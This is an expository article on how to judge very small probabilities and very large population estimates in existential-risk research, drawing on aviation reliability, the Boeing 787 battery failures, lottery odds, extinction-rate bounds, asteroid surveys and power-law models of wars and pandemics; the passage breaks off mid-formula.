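# Judging the credibility of extremely small probabilities and extremely large population estimates

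## What makes a very small or very large number credible

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. People who study it use probabilities as small as one in a billion and estimates of future population as large as 10^30, which rarely occur in other fields. These numbers affect arguments about which risks to guard against, because a tiny chance of losing an enormous future can be worse, by calculation, than a large chance of an ordinary disaster. Whether it really is worse depends on whether both numbers are credible.

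The credibility of a very small probability has to come mostly from how its author arrived at it, because waiting to see what happens rarely shows whether the figure was right. A weather forecaster who says "70%" too often finds out within a season. But if one person puts the chance of extinction this century at one in a million and another puts it at one in a thousand, the century will probably end without extinction, which will barely help anyone tell which estimate was better. Past events are little help either. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 numerical claims about existential hazards, across 13 kinds of hazard. Seth Baum replied to their review in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, pointing out that the most severe catastrophes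 have never happened, so nobody can calculate their probability directly from past events.

### Factors of ten

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so two figures that differ by three orders of magnitude differ by a factor of a thousand. In scientific notation, the exponent counts the factors of ten, so 10^7 is ten million and 10^-7 is one in ten million. A logarithmic scale spaces numbers by their exponents, so the step from one in a hundred to one in a thousand is as long as the step from one in a million to one in ten million.

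Aviation safety rules set a lower probability limit for more severe failures, with the limit falling a hundredfold at each grade of severity. According to the JTSB, Japan's transport accident investigator, a minor failure may occur up to about once in a thousand flight hours (10^-3 per flight hour). A major failure must stay below 10^-5, a hazardous one below 10^-7, and a catastrophic one, normally the loss of the aircraft with multiple deaths, below 10^-9.

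Ordinary measures of error are misleading in this range. Suppose an analyst estimates a probability as 10^-9 when the right answer is 10^-6. The absolute error is less than 0.000001, but with a billion lives at stake, the expected number of deaths is a thousand rather than one. Percentages also make very different errors look similar. An estimate that is a thousand times too low is 99.9% too low, and one that is a million times too low is 99.9999% too low. It is more useful to count how many factors of ten separate the estimate from the truth. By that measure, a one-in-a-billion estimate that is off by 50% is very accurate.

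### Three things called a probability

The word "probability" covers numbers with different origins. A probability can be a frequency in a record, which is the number of times something happened divided by the number of times it could have. It can be the output of a model, which is calculated from assumptions and is exactly as reliable as those assumptions. The best-known early method of this kind is Laplace's, which lists the equally possible cases and takes the fraction in which the event occurs. A probability can also be a person's degree of belief. In 1961, US military chiefs judged that a plan to invade Cuba had a 30% chance of success, which a report to President Kennedy described as "a fair chance".

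Philosophers classify probabilities by what they describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three main concepts: the support that evidence gives to a claim, an agent's confidence, and a physical feature of the world, such as the tendency of a radium atom to decay. A model's output may be an attempt to estimate any of the three, so asking where a published figure came from is a more practical way to judge it.

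The statistician David Spiegelhalter argues in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* that one can speak of "the" probability, a true value that an estimate could match, only in a few settings: dice, shuffled cards, lottery balls, large collections of gas molecules, and the inheritance of genes. Elsewhere, in his view, a probability expresses somebody's uncertainty and rests on assumptions that are often doubtful, but which people can test against what happens. He draws on the Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti, who wrote that probability does not exist. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, objects that de Finetti was rejecting only the idea of probability as an objective property of the world. On either reading, some judgements are worse than others, such as that of a man in Spiegelhalter's example who is 99.9% sure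 he can fly off his roof.

A number becomes misleading when people repeat a judgment as if it were a measurement. For example, someone enters an expert's hunch into a model, the model returns a figure with two decimal places, and someone else quotes that figure as though it had been counted. The forecasts of human extinction gathered by a 2022 tournament are degrees of belief, and averaging them does not turn them into frequencies.

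### What the figure is a figure of

A model's output is also conditional on the model being right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that when a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes the report's argument is sound. This stated probability is P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe (X) given that the argument is sound (A). A person deciding what to do usually has only this figure, but needs the overall probability, P(X), which allows for the chance that the argument is wrong.

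Most published figures are point estimates, which give a single number for an uncertain quantity without the range of values it might take. Often the number is an expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A lottery ticket with a 1 in 10.7 million chance of winning €2 million has an expected jackpot value of about 19 cents, though no ticket pays that amount.

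The mean of a skewed quantity, one whose possible values stretch much further in one direction than in the other, can be far from its median. Suppose an engineer thinks that the failure rate of some device is equally likely to be 10^-9, 10^-8, 10^-7, 10^-6 or 10^-5. The median, the value with as much probability above it as below, is 10^-7. The mean is about 2.2 × 10^-6, roughly 22 times the median, and nine tenths of it comes from the worst case. Both are accurate summaries of the same beliefs, but the mean is the relevant one for someone about to switch the device on, because it is the engineer's probability that the device will fail.

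The gap between the mean and the median widens fast with uncertainty. If the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ (in natural-log units), its mean exceeds its median by a factor of e^(σ²/2). That factor is about 14 when the standard deviation is one order of magnitude and about 40,000 when it is two. So a reader who isn't told whether a very large or very small "best estimate" is a mean or a median may misjudge it by several orders of magnitude, apart from any doubts about the evidence.

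### A lottery ticket and an aircraft battery

Take one in ten million, and look at two places where the figure turns up.

The first is the Irish Lotto. The national lottery's regulator puts the odds of winning the jackpot at 1 in 10.7 million, in an answer published by the Oireachtas (2024), the Irish parliament. TheJournal.ie gives the exact figure as 1 in 10,737,573. Anyone can calculate such odds. The Conversation's *Has winning the lottery jackpot become too difficult?* starts the calculation for the old British game, in which players picked six numbers out of 49. The first ball matches one of the six with probability 6/49. If it does, the second matches one of the remaining five with probability 5/48, and so on down to 1/44. Multiplying these six probabilities gives 1 in 13,983,816. The same calculation with 47 numbers gives the exact Irish figure.

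Ticket sales provide a check on lottery odds that does not depend on the mathematics. The Irish jackpot was won ten times in 2022 and ten times in 2023. At the official odds, ten wins a year correspond to roughly 107 million tickets, which can be compared with the lottery's accounts. The check is rough because luck changes the number of wins from year to year, winners can share a jackpot, and, according to the Oireachtas answer, "must-be-won" rules also affect the win rate. It could not distinguish odds of 1 in 10.7 million from odds of 1 in 9 million, but it would easily rule out odds of one in a million, at which the same sales would produce about a hundred winning tickets a year.

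The figure holds even if the model of the machine is wrong, which is a more important reason to trust it than the arithmetic. Exactly one combination comes up in each draw, so the probabilities of all 10,737,573 combinations must add up to one. If the machine secretly favours certain balls, any probability the bias adds to some combinations is taken from others. A ticket filled in at random therefore still wins with probability 1 in 10,737,573.

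When Boeing designed the 787 airliner, regulators expected it to be the first large passenger aircraft with permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, Boeing determined that a battery cell would vent (burst its safety seal and release gas or electrolyte) about once in 10 million flight hours. Because the new cell had no service record, its manufacturer, GS Yuasa, calculated a rate from about 14,000 larger industrial cells of similar design, among which it knew of no failures. Its analysis did not compare how the two kinds of cell were used or the conditions they worked in.

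In January 2013, batteries on two Boeing 787s failed within nine days. The worldwide fleet had flown about 50,000 hours by then, so the Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB) put the observed rate at 4 × 10^-5 per flight hour, 400 times the expected 10^-7. A rate based on two events is imprecise, and calculating it just after the second event biases it upward. Even so, if the rate had been 10^-7, the expected number of failures by that date would have been 0.005 and the chance of two or more about 1 in 80,000, so it is far easier to believe that the estimate was wrong.

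The problems were mostly outside the calculation. Boeing's analysis had identified overcharging as the only known way for a battery to produce both smoke and fire, and the company had required that it happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. The NTSB investigated a battery failure on an aircraft in Boston and found that overcharging had not caused it. A short circuit inside one cell had set off a self-sustaining rise in temperature, which spread to the other cells. Boeing had considered internal short circuits and concluded that the heat would stay in one cell, based partly on a single 2006 test in which GS Yuasa drove a nail through a cell. That test left out the battery's ground wire. When Japanese investigators repeated it with the wire connected, the heat spread.

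The two figures agree to within 10%, but the lottery figure is more credible because it rests on a complete list of outcomes and a countable number of tickets. The battery figure rested on an incomplete list of ways to fail. Engineers can't detect such a gap by adding up the probabilities, because the failure modes they have thought of don't have to sum to a known total. Estimates for most existential hazards have the same problem, and we can't check them against the record of many comparable planets, as we can check a battery estimate against a fleet of aircraft.

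### How small numbers become large ones

Very small probabilities and very large numbers are closely related. If an event has the same probability p in every year, whatever happened before, the chance that it first occurs in year k is (1 − p)^(k−1) × p, and the average of k is 1/p. A yearly probability of 1 in N therefore means an average wait of N years. Ord and colleagues cite an expert estimate of about one in a billion a year for a large asteroid impact, which means an average wait of about a billion years, or a chance of about one in ten million over a century.

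If an event has a 1 in N chance of happening each year, the average wait for it is N years, but individual waits vary widely. When N is large, the chance of getting through N years without the event is about 37%, and half of all waits end before about 0.69N years. The average is N years only if the yearly probability stays constant. Anyone who converts a one-in-a-billion risk this year into an average wait of a billion years therefore has to argue that the risk will stay the same for that long.

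A population estimate can also be converted into a hazard rate, which is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given period if it has not happened before. Suppose 100 million people are born every year until extinction, and extinction has a constant yearly hazard rate h. The expected number of people born from now on is then about 100 million divided by h. This is 10^12 if h is one in ten thousand, and 10^17 if h is one in a billion. The second population is 100,000 times larger only because the hazard rate is 100,000 times smaller. Under these assumptions, anyone who estimates 10^17 is also claiming that the yearly risk of extinction from all causes combined is about one in a billion.

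Usually nobody knows which hazard rate is right, and then the expected population becomes a sum of sizes weighted by probabilities. Give the higher rate a 99% chance of being correct and the lower rate 1%:

0.99 × 10^12 + 0.01 × 10^17 ≈ 10^15

The expected population is a thousand times the figure the analyst thinks almost certain, and 99.9% of it comes from a case she gives a 1% chance. Evidence about the likely case, however good, therefore has almost no effect on the total. If that 1% should have been one in 100,000, the expected population falls to about 2 × 10^12. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) gives an estimate of 10^30 future lives, which is also an expected value, driven mainly by scenarios in which humanity spreads through space and most people exist digitally.

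A large expected population can therefore be no more credible than the small probability used to calculate it, whether that is the probability of catastrophe in a given year or of the most expansive future. If the probability is off by three orders of magnitude, the expected population is too.

### What to ask of a figure

The credibility of a very small or very large number depends partly on how it was produced. A count, a model and an opinion can all yield 10^-7, and the figure looks the same in each case. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) concluded that people working on existential risk still frequently invoke claims based on poor implementations of a method, even where better ones exist. A figure that has passed through several documents should be traced to its original source to see which inputs were measured and which were supplied by judgement.

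Errors in some inputs barely affect an estimate, while errors in others change it by orders of magnitude. The JTSB criticised the battery calculation for using a statistical confidence level of 60% where 95% is common. The criticism was fair, but with no recorded failures, the stricter level would have raised the estimated rate only about threefold. The calculation also assumed that new cells in an aircraft would behave like industrial cells on the ground, and the possible error from that assumption had no such limit. If an author can name nothing that would change an estimate by a factor of ten, there is reason to suspect that the author has not looked for such an input.

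A very small probability is easier to discredit than to confirm. Fifty thousand flight hours were enough to discredit a rate of one in ten million, but the same hours without an incident would have done almost nothing to confirm it. Confirmation would have taken tens of millions of hours. Human history is too short to provide a comparable record for a yearly risk of one in a billion, so such an estimate has to be checked indirectly, by asking whether the measured inputs are right, whether the list of causes is complete, and how well the same method has predicted events common enough to count.

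## What a record without a catastrophe can show

A record without a catastrophe puts an easily calculated upper limit on the catastrophe's probability. For most of the hazards that worry extinction researchers, that limit is disappointingly high.

### The rule of three

Suppose an event has the same probability p in each of n independent trials, and in n trials it has never happened. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. A high p makes a long clean record unlikely, so an analyst can look for the value of p at which the record would have had only a 5% chance:

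(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a bad reaction, the 95% upper bound on the rate of bad reactions is 3/1,500, or 1 in 500.

The 3 comes from the choice of 5%, which corresponds to 95% confidence. An analyst who wants 99% confidence replaces it with 4.6, and one who accepts 60%, as the Boeing battery calculation did, replaces it with 0.9. The length of the record affects the bound far more than this choice does. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. This is different from the probability that the true rate is below the bound, which would depend on what else the analyst knows.

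*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, so the rule gives an upper bound on the yearly probability of extinction of 3/200,000, about 1 in 67,000, or roughly 0.15% per century. The record for nuclear war is much shorter, and the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 give a bound of 3.7% a year. A risk that high, continued for a century, would make a nuclear war about 98% likely. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore compatible with both a low and a very high yearly risk.

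A clean record barely distinguishes between probabilities below the bound. If the yearly probability of human extinction were one in a million, humanity would have had an 82% chance of lasting 200,000 years. If it were one in a billion, the chance would have been 99.98%. The two probabilities differ by a factor of a thousand, but the record is only 1.2 times as likely under the smaller one.

### A billion hours without a failure

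To support aviation's limit of 10^-9 catastrophic failures per flight hour at 95% confidence, engineers would need 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, of operation without a catastrophic failure. The limit is strict for a reason. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life.

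Engineers have looked for ways to avoid such long tests. In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the main ones in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Running many copies at once divides the time by the number of copies. But if a system fails on average once in 10^10 hours, even 10,000 copies would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. Removing bugs as they appear and projecting the improvement forward is hardly more practical. For six programs from an earlier experiment, the last bug that had to be removed to bring the projected failure rate down to the target would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. Even these estimates assume that a curve fitted to unreliable software still holds for nearly perfect software.

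Redundancy reduces software failures less than a simple calculation suggests, because separately written programs don't fail independently. In one design, three teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. If each program fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to make another fail.

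Testing can't confirm that programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours, and that fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 × 10^-10 per hour, more than 300 times too low. Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical methods cannot establish ultra-high reliability for such software, and that an experiment can disprove a model of joint failures but never confirm it at failure rates this low.

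Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same view after considering tests, past projects and mathematical proofs together. They returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found the basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment could reproduce real conditions and recognise a wrong answer. They also denied having set a universal numerical limit. Some nuclear protection systems could in principle consist of a few lines of code, and there might be good evidence that a program that simple contains no faults. Such evidence could support a tiny failure rate without a billion hours of running.

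### A best guess when nothing has happened

After n trials with no events, the obvious best guess of the probability, as opposed to an upper bound, is 0/n, or zero. Few people would accept that estimate for nuclear war. To get a positive estimate, an analyst needs a prior, the probability given to a claim before considering the evidence at hand.

Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n trials without an event, it gives the event a probability of 1/(n + 2) on the next trial. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary trials to the record, one of them with an event. If another prior is equivalent to adding a events in m imaginary trials, the estimate is a/(n + m).

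| Imaginary evidence in the prior | Nuclear war next year, after 81 clean years | Extinction next year, after 200,000 clean years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 event in 2 trials (Laplace) | 1.2% | 1 in 200,000 |
| Half an event in 1 trial (Jeffreys) | 0.6% | 1 in 400,000 |
| 1 event in 1,000 trials | 0.09% | 1 in 201,000 |
| 1 event in a billion trials | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The first three estimates span more than a factor of ten for nuclear war but only a factor of two for extinction, because 200,000 years of evidence far outweighs a thousand imaginary years. It doesn't outweigh a billion imaginary years, so a person who starts at one in a billion stays there, whatever the human record contains.

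Laplace's prior has an odd implication. Before any evidence, it would have given humanity an even chance of extinction in the first year. It is also pessimistic over long periods, because after n clean trials it gives only roughly even odds that the next n will be clean too. Applied to the years since 1945, that means about a 50% chance of nuclear war in the next 81 years. Littlewood and Strigini derived the same pattern for software, using a prior meant to represent complete ignorance. To claim even odds that a program will run for another billion hours without failing, an engineer would need to have already watched it run for a billion hours. An engineer who claims a median of a million hours before failure after testing for only a thousand must essentially have believed in the million from the start.

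When someone cites a clean record in support of a probability far below 1/n, the estimate is that low because of the prior, so the evidence for the prior needs checking.

### Which record counts

Priors often come from a reference class, a group of cases similar enough to stand in for the one in question. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a development method that has succeeded on every previous project. After ten successes in ten projects, Laplace's rule still gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance of failure. A new product, perhaps for a new kind of aircraft, also may not belong in the same reference class as the earlier ones.

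The same choice arises for human extinction, where even the starting date is open. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) bounded the risk from all natural causes together, including unknown ones. They assumed a constant extinction rate μ, so that the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). They then calculated how much less likely humanity's survival so far would be at each rate than at a very low rate of 10^-8 a year. Their looser criterion excludes rates that make survival less than a tenth as likely, and their stricter one excludes only those that make it less than a millionth as likely. In effect, this is the rule of three with 2.3 or 13.8 in place of 3.

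| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly bound, looser criterion | Yearly bound, strict criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

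Starting the record at the origin of *Homo* instead of at the Ethiopian fossils makes the bound ten times tighter without any new evidence about what might kill people. It also requires counting survival by genus, not species. Several species of *Homo* died out during those 2 million years, and someone asking about the extinction of our own species could reasonably count those extinctions as catastrophes.

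The team checked its bounds against other extinction records. Estimates of mammal extinction rates varied almost 80-fold, from 0.023 to 1.8 per million species a year, but all were below the bounds for *Homo sapiens*. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a background rate for vertebrates of 2 extinctions per 10,000 species per century, or 1 in 500,000 a year for each species, which is also consistent with the bounds. Hominin species, meaning humans and their close extinct relatives, typically lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. There have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million.

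Individual hazards provided another test, because the bound would be wrong if a catastrophe certain to kill everyone happened more often than it allows. Nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts are far too rare to contradict the bound. Estimates of how often a supervolcano ejects more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material range from once in 1.1 million years to once in 17,000 years, and the higher frequency exceeds the 1-in-87,000 bound. But the largest eruption of the past 2 million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it, so eruptions of this size evidently don't have to cause extinction.

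These bounds hold only for hazards that have stayed constant or declined. They don't cover nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, and modern travel could make even a natural disease more dangerous than it was for scattered bands of hunters. But anyone who claims that natural disease now carries more than a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of extinction has to argue that modern conditions have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the most optimistic bound.

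Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also show that if the rate varies, the bound applies to its average. This matters for nuclear war. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. A year that dangerous is consistent with a 3.7% average, because it would account for between an eighth and a quarter of all the risk that the bound allows for the 81 years. Using the past average as a forecast assumes that the coming years will resemble the past.

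### Only survivors can look back

People can examine the human record only because humanity has survived. If a catastrophe wiped out the civilisations on 990 of a thousand planets, the ten that remained would all look back on a past without extinction, just as they would if the catastrophe had never been possible. This distortion, called a selection effect, arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them.

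Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, tried to measure it. In their simplest model, a catastrophe has probability P of happening in some period of the past, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Given that humans exist today, the probability that it happened is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 1 in 11. The true probability is 5.5 times what survivors would expect to find in their past, and the ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. They concluded that we should have no confidence in historical records as a guide to events that would certainly have killed everyone, and raised the same objection to a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe.

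Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this worry and found its effect small. In their simplest model, a species becomes capable of studying its past through a chance event such as the origin of language. If extinction rates were very high, most of the few species that got that far would have done so quickly and would see a short record. A long record is therefore still evidence against high rates, and the bounds on the extinction rate loosen by less than a factor of two. The correction is large only if observers need a nearly fixed time to appear. If that takes 200,000 years, every observer sees at least 200,000 years of survival, however dangerous the world. The team thought this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

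*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that no correction was needed. In one of its examples, a man flips a coin many times to estimate its bias. His dog has a fixed chance of barking whenever it sees heads, and it never barks. The silence is evidence that there were few heads, but once the man has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the silence.

The algebra for eruptions works the same way. The probability of k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal, is

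C(n,k) × P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to place k eruptions among n periods. The survival factor Q^k is the same for every value of P, so it cancels when one compares different values. Ćirković and colleagues' own general formula has this form. Their figure of 5.5 answers a different question: what survivors should expect to find if they already know that P is 0.5. Survivors who find eruptions in 1 of every 11 periods shouldn't conclude that P is 0.5, because their long survival is itself strong evidence that eruptions are rare. On Thomas's analysis the two effects cancel, and the observed frequency is a fair estimate. He makes the same criticism of the adjusted bounds on human extinction. They take the emergence of observers as given, when it is part of the evidence, and once it is put back the original bounds return, even if observers need a fixed time to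 appear.

The algebra is hard to fault, but it depends on a premise about how to treat one's own existence. Consider a researcher who studies the diet of ten centenarians, all of whom have avoided fatal heart attacks for a century. Their survival is weak evidence about their diet if he chose them because they were 100, but strong evidence if he chose them when they were young. Thomas holds that we should treat the Earth's history as an ordinary chance process, which makes our case like that of the people chosen young. He acknowledges that philosophers dispute how one's own existence should affect such probabilities. The dispute has limited practical importance for natural human extinction, since most of the proposed corrections are small and the records of other mammals don't depend on human survival. It matters more for events that would sterilise the whole planet, because no other species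 could have survived one to leave a record of it.

### Counting asteroids

There is much better evidence about asteroid impacts. Craters preserve a record hundreds of millions of years long, and telescopes can find asteroids that are still in orbit.

According to the frequencies that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected, asteroids at least 1 kilometre across hit Earth once every 500,000 years, and those at least 5 kilometres across once every 6 million. Impacts that throw up enough dust and sulphur to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about once every 15 million years. That rate is already more than 200 times lower than the 1-in-67,000 bound from human survival, and such an impact would not necessarily kill everyone.

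The crater record also has gaps. Erosion removes old craters, and humans could never find a crater from a recent impact large enough to have prevented them from evolving. The Moon erodes much more slowly, but Ćirković and colleagues point out that scientists can't yet date many of its craters precisely, and that most of the large ones come from an unusual bombardment about 4 billion years ago. They accept that direct searches for asteroids now matter more than craters in estimating the hazard. A telescope survey counts objects that could hit the Earth in future, whether or not similar objects hit it in the past, so neither erosion nor the fact that humans survived distorts the count.

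A survey can also identify individual asteroids and predict their paths, while a historical frequency gives only an average rate of impact. One impact by a 5-kilometre asteroid every 6 million years means a chance of about 1 in 60,000 per century. If astronomers have found nine tenths of such asteroids and calculated that none will hit the Earth this century, only the undiscovered tenth still poses a risk, and the chance falls to about 1 in 600,000. This estimate depends on how complete the survey is, which astronomers can test by checking how often a new search turns up objects they already know. Comets from the outer solar system, and a possible population of very dark objects, are harder to count.

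The estimated probability of impact for a single asteroid can change within days. Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an object roughly 60 metres across, in December 2024. It was large enough to devastate a city but far too small to threaten humanity. NASA's estimate of the chance of it hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1% in late January 2025, reached 3.1% on 18 February, and fell to 0.004% by 24 February.

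The calculation was correct. After a few weeks of observations, the asteroid could have been anywhere along a long strip on that day in 2032, and the Earth covered a small part of it. Each new observation shortened the strip. While the Earth was still inside, it covered a growing share of the strip, so the probability of an impact rose. Once the strip no longer included the Earth, the probability fell sharply.

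Such a rise is common even when the forecasts are sound. If 300 asteroids each have a 1% chance of impact, about three will hit, and their probabilities will pass 3% on the way to certainty. For the 3% forecasts to be accurate, those three must be 3% of all the asteroids that reach that level, so about 97 that eventually miss must reach it too.

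## Extrapolating from common events to extreme ones

Unlike the asteroids that might hit the Earth, the next century's wars and epidemics can't be counted in advance, so researchers usually start from the smaller ones on record to estimate the probability of one that kills billions of people. They fit a curve relating the size of past events to how often they happened, then extend it to sizes nobody has seen.

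### Power laws

The usual curve is a power law. If X is an event's death toll and x0 is the smallest toll that the curve covers, then

P(X > x) = (x0/x)^a

Every tenfold increase in the toll divides the probability by 10^a. A small exponent a means a heavy tail, in which very large events are rare but common enough to dominate averages and totals. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the curve is a straight line, so it is easy to extend to larger tolls.

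Suppose disasters that kill more than 100,000 people happen once a decade, and someone wants to know how often one would kill all 8 billion people alive. Eight billion is 80,000 times 100,000, so if death tolls follow a power law with tail exponent a, the chance that one of these disasters kills everyone is 1 in 80,000^a.

| Exponent a | Chance that a disaster killing 100,000 kills 8 billion | Yearly probability, at one such disaster a decade |
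|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 280 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 0.7 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 800,000 |

Historical data rarely pin down the exponent well enough to choose between these rows. The standard estimate of a is the number of events divided by the sum of ln(x/x0) over those events, and its standard error is about a/√n. With 50 disasters and an estimate of 0.7, the standard error is 0.1, so the 95% range runs from about 0.5 to 0.9. Across that range, the chance in the middle column goes from 1 in 280 to 1 in 26,000.

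Even this range assumes the line stays straight. Suppose the true curve is the power law with a = 0.5, multiplied by e^(−x/100,000,000), so that it bends downwards as death tolls approach 100 million. Out of 50 disasters, the straight line predicts five with more than 10 million deaths and the bent one predicts about 4.5, a difference too small to detect in any historical record. At 8 billion deaths, the probability is 1 in 280 on the straight line and less than 1 in 10^37 on the bent one.

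Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a set of data, offers some justification for extending a curve. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which events exceed a high threshold u follow a single family of curves more and more closely as u rises:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with a = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential and falls off much faster. If ξ is negative, the largest possible event has size u + σ/|ξ|. An analyst can therefore estimate the shape of the tail from the largest events alone. But the analyst can't tell from the theorem how high the threshold has to be. In the bent example, an analyst who set it at 100,000 deaths would find a power law, although the true tail is exponential.

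### Biological attacks and wars

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, extended power laws to human extinction. Earlier research had put the exponent for terrorist attacks with chemical and biological weapons at about 0.5. They started the curve at one death, so the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people was 1 in 5,000,000,000^0.5, or about 1 in 71,000. They assumed that one attack happens a year and that a tenth of attacks this large would eventually lead to extinction, which gave a yearly extinction risk of 1.4 × 10^-6.

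Their estimate for biological warfare used an exponent of 0.41, based on 97 wars between 1820 and 1997. At that exponent, about 1 war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed a new war every two years, attributed a tenth of the wars this large to biological weapons, and again assumed that a tenth of those would end in extinction. This gave an extinction probability of 5 × 10^-7 a year.

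Both calculations have a problem at the lower end of the curve. A power law gives the probability that an event above x0 reaches some larger size, so the yearly rate should count only events above x0. But the figure of one attack a year came from records that include hoaxes, threats and attacks that hurt nobody. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents listed for 1972 to 2014, only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone. If deadly attacks happen about once in 40 years, the estimate is about 40 times too high.

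For wars, by contrast, the estimate is probably too low. Standard lists of wars between states include only those with at least 1,000 battle deaths. If all 97 wars meet that threshold, the curve should start at 1,000 deaths instead of one, and the estimated share of wars that kill more than 5 billion people rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 560.

The extrapolation for attacks is also extremely long, because the deadliest incident on the list, the anthrax letters, killed five people, and 5 billion deaths is nine orders of magnitude more. When the curve starts at one death, changing the exponent by 0.1 changes the answer about ninefold. Millett and Snyder-Beattie called the method naive and offered the results only as rough orders of magnitude, though they also considered the results conservative because the historical record can't reflect future technology that makes biological weapons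 easier to build. In a survey they cited alongside the power laws, the median estimate of the chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100 was 2%, a yearly average more than a hundred times their figure for attacks.

Wars have left a better record than biological attacks. In the 1940s, the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that the sizes of wars follow a power law. Clauset's *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) tested this on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, which began about once every two years. For the roughly half with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, a power law with an exponent of 0.53 (standard error 0.07) fitted the data well. If the power law also holds for much larger wars, a war with a billion battle deaths should happen about once in 2,000 years. Moving the exponent by one standard error changes that to about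 900 or 4,500 years.

This is a much shorter extrapolation, since a billion deaths is about 60 times the number of battle deaths recorded for the Second World War. It still assumes that nothing stops a war from growing once it is larger than any so far. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) reports that civil wars tend to de-escalate once they have become very large, but wars between states show a persistent risk of escalating further. This supports a heavy tail for wars between states within the range of sizes on record, but it doesn't establish that states could or would go on fighting after losing a billion soldiers.

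### Averages that miss the largest events

When a power law has an exponent of 1 or less, its mean is infinite. A real death toll can't exceed the world's population, so the true mean is finite, but the average of a short record usually underestimates it. If the power law from the worked example with a = 0.5 is cut off at 8 billion deaths, the true mean is 28 million deaths per disaster. Yet in half of all records of 20 disasters, the average would be below about 6 million. Most of the mean comes from giant disasters that a short record is unlikely to include. The few records that include such a disaster have averages far enough above the true mean to balance the low ones.

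Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, made this case for two thousand years of war. Taleb, who has also disputed with the psychologist Philip Tetlock how well anyone can judge rare events, and Cirillo wanted to use extreme value theory on a quantity with a distant upper limit. They first stretched the scale. If H is the world's population, and the smallest toll in the data is negligible beside it, a toll of Y becomes approximately

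Z = −H × ln(1 − Y/H)

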